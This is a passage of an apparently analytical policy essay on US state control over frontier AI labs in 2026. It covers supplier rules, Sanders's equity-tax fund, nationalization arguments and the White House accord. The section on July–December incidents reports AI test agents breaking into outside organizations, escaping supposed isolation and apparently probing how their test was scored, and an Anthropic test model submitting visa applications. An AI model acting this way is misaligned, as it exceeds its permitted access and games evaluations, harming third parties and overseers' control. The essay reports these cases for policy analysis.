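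Trump had nearly signed a version with a longer review. In *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, Buntz (2026) reports that Trump canceled a signing ceremony on May 21, hours before it was due to start. Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had called to argue that the draft's 90-day window would slow American labs in their competition with China. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) also describes the draft as nearly identical to the final order, and adds that the White House had already invited top AI executives. In the example above, a 90-day window measured the same way would have opened on June 3.

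Critics of unelected executives' power could fairly cite these phone calls, since two of the callers ran companies whose models the government would be examining. The decision was still formally accountable because an elected president made it. The callers also cited competition with China as a reason for the government to do less. In 2024, the China commission had used the same competition to call for a large government program.

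### Rules for military suppliers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. In it, Trump limited suppliers' power without using the phrase "any lawful use". One rule covers what suppliers can do to a model, and another covers when agencies must stop using a supplier.

Under the first rule, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

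The second requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can do this for default, if the supplier broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company such as Palantir could not keep supplying an excluded lab's model inside its own product. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and urgent operational needs, and must report them to the White House. Such an exception could cover the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos.

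Ending a contract is the remedy that Dean Ball had recommended in March instead of the supply-chain designation.

Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations read the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Trump may well have intended that, but the wording covers only a supplier's ability to stop or change a system, which a contract clause doesn't necessarily provide.

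| What the supplier does | Likely result under the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Bans a use in the contract, but cannot shut the model off | Unclear, because the supplier can object but may be unable to prevent the use |
| Keeps the power to shut the model off remotely | Not allowed |
| Changes its safety filters without asking | Not allowed if the change is material |
| Trains the model to refuse some requests, and discloses this | Unclear, because agencies must also ensure that models are "steerable" and "controllable" |

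Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon had fit the first and last rows. OpenAI's February agreement fits the third, because the company can change its filters as it chooses. Read literally, the first rule was therefore a bigger problem for OpenAI, which had accepted "all lawful purposes", than for Anthropic, which had refused. The Pentagon could solve this by requiring OpenAI to get approval for each material change.

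"Any lawful use" was already formally a standing rule within the Pentagon, because Hegseth's January strategy required the phrase in every contract for AI services by July 8. Trump did not extend that requirement to other agencies, but he applied the two new rules to the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role. The memorandum does not set terms for ordinary purchases by civilian agencies. The strategy and the memorandum are both executive policy, so a later president or defense secretary could replace them without congressional approval.

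The memorandum does little to restrict the uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that would not stop an agency from compiling files on Americans from records it had lawfully bought. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service". Trump also canceled the guidance issued under Biden's memorandum, which included a list of prohibited uses.

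He gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and told him to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. The update could also test OpenAI's assurance that later policy changes would not loosen its contract.

Trump's introduction comes closer to the legitimacy claim than the earlier federal plans did. He wrote that trust in the armed forces rests on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability, from our democratic process" down to the people who carry out the mission. This reason concerns accountability to the public and doesn't depend on a foreign rival. But he justified the rule about suppliers by the need "to protect American warfighters", and a model that fails in combat would endanger them just as much if voters had elected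 the supplier's board.

Other parts of the memorandum rely on partnership with companies. Agencies are to help "willing" companies protect their models from theft by sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and strengthening data center security. Agencies may also develop AI themselves where commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs, but Trump did not tell them to build a rival to the frontier labs.

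### Two ideas of public ownership

On the day he signed the military memorandum, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give Americans an ownership stake, which he called "a partnership with the American public". Buntz also cites a report that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government buying shares.

Sanders had announced his own plan a few days earlier. Asked about the overlap, Trump said that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". Both men wanted the public to own part of the AI industry, but Trump was talking about a deal with the companies, while Sanders wanted to require it by law.

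Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. The tax would cover chip companies such as Nvidia as well as the frontier labs. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so that the public would receive half of only the AI business.

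Each company would pay the tax in newly issued shares, which would go into a public fund. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a lab with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the fund half. If it issued only 50, the fund would own 50 out of 150, or a third.

| Owner | Shares before | Value before | Shares after | Part of the lab after | Value after |
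|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 20 | $20 billion | 20 | 10% | $10 billion |
| Investors | 50 | $50 billion | 50 | 25% | $25 billion |
| Employees | 30 | $30 billion | 30 | 15% | $15 billion |
| Public fund | 0 | $0 | 100 | 50% | $50 billion |

The existing owners keep all their shares, but each one is worth half as much, because the lab has twice as many shares and no new money. If the fund had paid $100 billion for its stake, the lab would have been worth $200 billion, and the old shares would have kept their value.

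Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares, it would also have to give the fund an equal number. If the lab gave its employees 10 more shares, it would owe the fund another 10, and the fund would then own 110 of 220 shares, still half.

### What the state could do with half the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The fund would receive the same kinds of shares as the existing owners, in the same proportions, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carried ten votes each, the fund would get an equal number of ten-vote shares.

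With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholder votes, but it could not win a vote if every other shareholder opposed it. In practice, some shareholders don't vote, and if the owners of 10 old shares did not, the fund would have a majority, with 100 of the 190 votes cast. The commission would also choose as many directors as its votes allowed, which Sanders expected to be half of each board. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

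Equity stakes are step 5 on the scale of state control, and this one comes close to a takeover. The state could veto major decisions and often win votes outright, so it could sometimes direct a lab against its other owners' will.

The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Elected politicians would therefore choose the commissioners but could not give them orders.

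If the bill had been law in February, during the dispute over Claude, the commission's directors at Anthropic could have cited public safety to support the two exceptions that the Pentagon demanded the company remove. Both sides could have claimed to represent the public. The bill does not list national security among the commission's goals, although one commissioner must represent "public safety or national security interests". Hegseth's argument that the decision belongs to the commander in chief would have applied to the commissioners almost as much as to Amodei.

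### Common knowledge and democratic control

Sanders's main reason for taking the shares is that companies built AI from humanity's books, art, computer code, research and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes, "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." This argument would apply equally to a model with no military use.

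This is a better argument for sharing money than for taking voting power. A musician whose song appears in a film can fairly expect a royalty, but not a say in how the film ends. The argument also applies to people outside the United States, who wrote many of those books and programs but would get nothing from a fund that pays only Americans.

Sanders often compares the fund to those that Norway and Alaska built from oil. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Sanders could reply that the public has at least as strong a claim to its own writing as a state has to its oil, but that argument would support paying the writers, many of whom are not hard to identify.

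Sanders has a second argument for the votes. He objects that a handful of billionaires are deciding the future of AI with "virtually no democratic input", and told reporters that the commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now", as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports. This argument is very close to the legitimacy claim, since it concerns who answers to the public and does not depend on a foreign rival. Its first premise differs, because Sanders is worried mainly about power over jobs and daily life, not power to win wars.

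The promised payments are less certain than the votes. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that distributing 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 for every American, which would cost $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because companies pay dividends to all their shareholders, they would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive its half. Sanders admitted that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

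Trump gave a simpler reason, saying there was "so much money" that companies could give pieces of it to the public. He did not argue that executives had too much power. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), some of his supporters did, and Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast had for months aired attacks on the power held by a few unelected technologists. A public stake without voting rights would not address that complaint. An essay from the LPE Project, which supports public ownership, predicts that private negotiations between Trump and the companies would produce a nonvoting stake, and that this administration or the next could undo it without consulting the public.

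### Thierer, Marcus and the referee problem

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both plans. He thinks both plans rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competition and experiment. In his view, people learn which ideas work in a market because many firms try different ones and customers abandon the failures. He expects that a government with a stake in the labs would start choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also fears for free speech if the state co-owns the systems people use to find information.

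One reply is that Sanders's bill would keep the companies separate and forbid the commission from coordinating them. The American Action Forum doubts that this would work, because the public directors at every lab would have the same legal goals and would probably vote the same way. That seems right, since a ban on coordination is hard to enforce among people who already agree.

Another reply is that Thierer is answering a different question. Someone who thinks elected officials must control decisive weapons could accept slower innovation in exchange, as Americans do with nuclear weapons. Thierer's alternatives are more helpful here than his objections. He would prefer broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone, and such rules would let legislators limit AI without the government owning any of it.

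DeHaven's main worry is that the government would have a financial stake in AI companies it oversees. It already buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model is dangerous, the lab that built it is half owned by a public fund, and a delay would cut the lab's value by $20 billion. The fund would lose $10 billion. An honest tester might ignore the loss, but the officials who decide how hard to press the lab would have a new reason to go easy on it.

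Buntz reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, concerned about customers abroad, predicted that "nobody" would trust an American lab if Washington owned part of it, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. He is probably right that some foreign governments would choose other suppliers, though "nobody" is too strong. A 5% stake without votes would not give officials access to customers' data or a model's weights, but it would be much harder to reassure a European defense ministry if Washington held half the votes and half the board seats.

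Foreign customers may leave even if the government buys no shares. Simon Koser, a founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told Buntz before Trump's remarks that treating AI as a national security matter might push European companies and governments toward Mistral, a French lab. The military memorandum could add to European doubts, because it requires the Pentagon's suppliers to get federal approval before changing some of their systems. Marcus's objection is therefore partly to close ties between the labs and the state, which partnership also creates.

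### Where the proposals stood by December

In July, news reports described discussions about giving the government 5% of OpenAI. Altman suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI later sought, 5% would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* cites a report that Anthropic had held no such talks.

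Sanders's bill had not become law by December, and Roll Call had considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In an August report summarized by IANS (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that it takes private property without compensation, and the government would answer that it is a tax.

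Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sponsored a less drastic House proposal that would give the government no shares or votes in AI companies. It would tax large AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, according to Osmonbekov (2026). The rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care.

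Trump returned to the subject in an interview with *TIME* after the companies signed a voluntary accord with him in September. He flatly said no when asked about nationalizing the frontier labs, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, but said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. No deal with either company had been announced by the start of December.

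His administration had been much less hesitant elsewhere. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a Cato Institute count of the administration's holdings, which were acquired without approval from Congress. The largest, about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, came with no board seat. In late November Trump said he had also considered a stake in Nvidia but was worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. Nvidia's board had just reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under heavy lobbying from the White House. If that is true, the government had more influence over who ran Nvidia, where it owned no shares, than its stake gave it at Intel.

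## July–December 2026: AI agent incidents, calls for state control and the White House accord

Until the summer of 2026, critics of private control had mostly asked whether company executives should be the ones giving orders to powerful AI. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' computers. The disclosures gave people reason to ask also whether the companies could make their systems follow orders.

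In July, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI learned only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. On September 1, OpenAI classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its own safety framework. Labs now had more difficulty answering demands for outside control by pointing to their good intentions, because OpenAI had not intended the July attack and had needed days to discover its own part in it.

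### Calls for binding rules and a slower pace

Most of the demands that followed were based on safety. A government lab that lost track of its agents would be as dangerous as OpenAI, even if its director answered to an elected president.

On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. It also backed several bills meant to stop AI models from adding to the threat of biological weapons, according to Politico reporting relayed in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. Mandatory rules would give elected legislators more power over the labs, but OpenAI wanted them for safety. They would also bind its competitors, unlike a promise by OpenAI alone.

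Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, having the industry coordinate how fast it develops new models, and seeking cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Amodei was concerned about "loss of control" over AI, and that Altman and Musk supported him.

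This is also a safety argument. An outside evaluator would limit what executives can hide, but voters would not have chosen the evaluator either. Companies might still need the government's help to coordinate a slowdown, since an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the concerns and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

Axios reported in September that Senator Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A year earlier, he had co-written the bill that listed nationalization among the options for managing superintelligence. The inquiry concerned a safety failure, but it also made a company answer to an elected official, though it did not transfer any decision from the company to the state.

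### Ackerman's case for confiscation

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, went much further, arguing in the news outlet Zeteo on October 30 that the public should take over the AI companies. Many readers thought he wanted a bailout, and one pointed out that France had paid owners heavily when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. On November 2 Ackerman republished much of the column, clarifying that the owners hold a weapon of mass destruction and should be paid nothing for it.

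He calls this "a sovereignty question" and wants the people to win it. His claim is about legitimacy, because he objects to a few private owners holding such a weapon and would still object if China had no AI industry. But he mixes it with complaints that would also apply to elected owners. He considers the owners untrustworthy, expects their products to destroy white-collar jobs, and quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

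Ackerman's complaints are also in tension with each other. He describes the executives as con men and notes a common suspicion that they predict catastrophe to inflate their companies' value. If that suspicion is right, the first premise of the legitimacy claim is doubtful, because the state would be seizing some overvalued software companies rather than a decisive weapon. He says that people outside the labs cannot tell which it is, and that it may be both. That is a good reason to make the labs open their records to inspectors, but a weaker reason to confiscate the labs before anyone has inspected them.

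Ackerman starts from a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. By his account, it would let regulators block the release of a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He reads this as Anthropic's permission for AI to kill up to 50 people at a time. That isn't quite fair, because courts could still punish harms below the threshold for blocking a release. But where to set that threshold is a political decision, and the first draft came from a company that sells AI models.

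Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, but it does not fit his plan well because the government pays for what it orders under the act. The original 1950 act also allowed the president to requisition some property for fair payment, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. Congress could pass a new law to take over the labs, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to compensate the owners.

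### Who would control a nationalized lab

The act gives its powers to the president, so if Trump had followed Ackerman's advice in November, he and Hegseth would have gained control of the labs. Eight months earlier, Hegseth had excluded one of those labs for keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ackerman warns that the AI industry is embedding itself in the "Security State", and nationalization would complete that process. Forethought had worried in 2024 that any government might abuse a single AGI project, whereas this objection is to particular officials whom supporters of nationalization already distrust.

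Ackerman could answer that he is writing for "a resurgent American left", which might carry out the policy after winning an election. But the legal power to seize the labs without paying would outlast that government, and the next president could take charge of any labs already seized.

The government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 somewhat supports the objection. On June 12 the administration ordered the company to restrict its Mythos model and the consumer version, Fable 5, to US citizens. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The order took the form of export controls signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and led Anthropic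 to take both models down.

Export controls can stop a product from being used within the United States because American law may treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there as an export. Suppose 600 of a lab's 2,000 engineers are foreign citizens, and the lab sells a chatbot to millions of people whose citizenship it doesn't know. To obey an order like Lutnick's, it would have to block those engineers from accessing the product and check every customer's citizenship. Until it could do that, its only safe option would be to switch the model off.

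Ten days earlier, Trump had ruled out using his order on model testing to create mandatory licensing. Axios described the export controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that might eventually reach other labs. The government had used a different law to impose much of the licensing that Trump had ruled out under the testing order.

The controls also took Mythos away from the National Security Agency, whose analysts had been using it to find weaknesses in classified American networks. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* criticizes this loss and calls the administration's feud with Anthropic "more political than technical". If that is right, officials used a security power in a political quarrel and made the country less secure. But if a Chinese group really had gained access to Mythos, almost any administration would have acted quickly. The public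 evidence does not settle which motive mattered more, but it shows that the executive branch could stop a lab from selling its best model without a vote in Congress, and for a reason that belongs to the race argument. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, so the takedown was not permanent for the Fable line.

The Bulwark essay argues that Congress should respond to an executive branch that acts without supervision by using its existing powers to organize, fund and oversee the intelligence agencies. The essay does not discuss nationalization, but Congress would need to do the same for a nationalized lab, and the essay argues that Congress was not doing this even for the existing agencies.

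### What the companies promised in September

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had decided to call all AI "super intelligence", and an executive order that day required agencies to use the term where the law allowed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition. The accord therefore covers the models companies were already building, and its title does not mean the government thought machines had far surpassed people.

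The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, in which the companies agreed to four layers of control.

| Layer | Its job | Who chooses the people |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems | The company |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | The company |
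| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | The company |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure someone fixes the problems | The company's board |

These promises address what went wrong in July. A team assigned to check the controls might have noticed sooner that 1,200 agents were less isolated than OpenAI believed. The outside auditor also matters because labs had done much of their own safety testing, according to Business Standard.

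None of the people in the table works for the government or answers to it. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a lab's agents can escape from their test environment, and recommends stopping work on the model for a month. The board committee refuses because a competitor is about to release a similar model. Under the accord, the auditor has nobody to appeal to, and officials have no power to order the pause. If the auditor resigned, the lab could look for a more agreeable replacement.

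*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". It could still have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that publicly promises an independent audit but doesn't carry one out might be accused of deception. The companies also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

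The accord's structure resembles the corporate accounting rules that Congress tightened in 2002 after scandals at Enron and other companies. Those rules cover internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. Public companies choose their own auditors, much as the AI labs will. But the accord has no equivalent of the federal regulator that inspects those auditors, or of the prison terms that executives can face for knowingly certifying false accounts.

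In the accord, the signers declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This contrasts sharply with Hegseth's complaint in February about "unelected tech executives". An official could support both, because Hegseth was talking about military operations and the accord is mostly about how companies develop and test models. But the accord leaves executives in charge of how companies build AI, which the legitimacy claim also covers. Amodei was one of those executives, and four days before the accord, a federal appeals court had allowed the Pentagon to exclude his company as a supply-chain risk.

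### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth as a member and David Sacks as an outside participant. Sacks was among the callers who objected in May to a longer government review of new models. N1 reports that four people in the technology sector told Politico that Trump had not broadly informed the industry beforehand.

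The president created the task force, and no new statute gives it power over the labs. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that it is to consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing authorities. The group can therefore advise and coordinate, while its members use the powers their agencies already have. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and the Pentagon can end contracts.

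The group's charter gives it 120 days, though White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles can extend that or pass the work to another agency. The group must report on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It will also examine whether the law should require labs to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. If Congress or an agency with the authority to do so imposed that requirement, it would be a compulsory measure, which is step 4 on the scale of state control.

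According to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, the charter makes the labs ultimately responsible for the risks of their models and has the government monitor change and enforce existing law. A company can be responsible for a risk without having the right to decide whether to take it. An airline, for example, is responsible for its planes but can't fly one that regulators have grounded. The charter would fit the legitimacy claim if it came with a comparable power to block a model, but the task force has no such power of its own.

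Trump said the group was meant to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World" in the technology. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News. Both were making the race argument. Trump also promised to protect Americans' interests, but he did not say that company executives lacked the standing to decide what those interests require.

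### The first meeting and its critics

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. If the 120-day clock started then, it ends on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

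The leaders asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". They also planned a system for labs to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards). But they did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Nobody had yet said what would happen to a lab that ignored the warning.

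Michael is responsible for building the warning system, which may be awkward for Anthropic because he called the company a "hostile party" in March. Pentagon officials might later use a lab's prompt report of an embarrassing failure to justify excluding it, but a lab that reports late risks a punishment that has yet to be determined. A legal duty to report could solve part of the problem if it also limited what officials may do with the reports, as some aviation safety reporting systems do.

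Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the risk-management methods of the Federal Reserve and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to lead. Both agencies can punish companies under laws that Congress passed. Without similar laws for AI, he could use the agencies' methods but would lack their authority to make companies comply.

Two House Democrats criticized the group. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, according to Hindustan Times. Gottheimer's question is practical. Trahan's complaint is closer to the legitimacy claim, but she aimed it at the executive branch, saying that public accountability takes more than a decision by presidential appointees.

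### New offices and new deadlines

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in an October 13 memo and announced it on November 5. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and develop guidance for prosecutors. Its main targets are foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other crimes. It could help bring a case against a lab that broke the law, but it has no authority over what a law-abiding lab builds. Under the memo, the task force is also to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

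Attorney General Todd Blanche said AI development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). His wording suggests that he did not want the state to take over the labs.

On November 13 the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, said it would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority". Two weeks earlier, Ackerman had used the language of sovereignty to argue for taking the companies from their owners. Stanley's office planned no such takeover, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that its existing programs and partnerships were to continue without interruption.

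| Measure | Step on the scale of state control | Why |
|---|---|---|
| June export controls on Anthropic | 4 | The company had to obey |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as Ackerman describes it | 4, if it became law | Regulators could block a release |
| White House accord | Below 3 | Private auditors check the labs, and officials gain no right to test a model |
| Super Intelligence Force's warning system | Below 3, or 4 if the law required reports | Officials learn about incidents but do not test models before release |
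| Justice Department task force | No change | It coordinates the enforcement of existing laws |
| Renamed Pentagon office | No change | Its programs and partnerships continue |

On December 3, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the accord's signatories and set deadlines for some of its promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. They are also to announce by then how they will monitor their models and keep them out of systems they should not enter. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

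The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a lab has hired an auditor. They do not determine how thorough the audit must be or whether the public will see the results. The new Congress meets in January, and Engadget expects its Democratic majorities to investigate the AI companies. A committee could subpoena an auditor's findings, which would let elected legislators examine a lab's controls without first passing a law.
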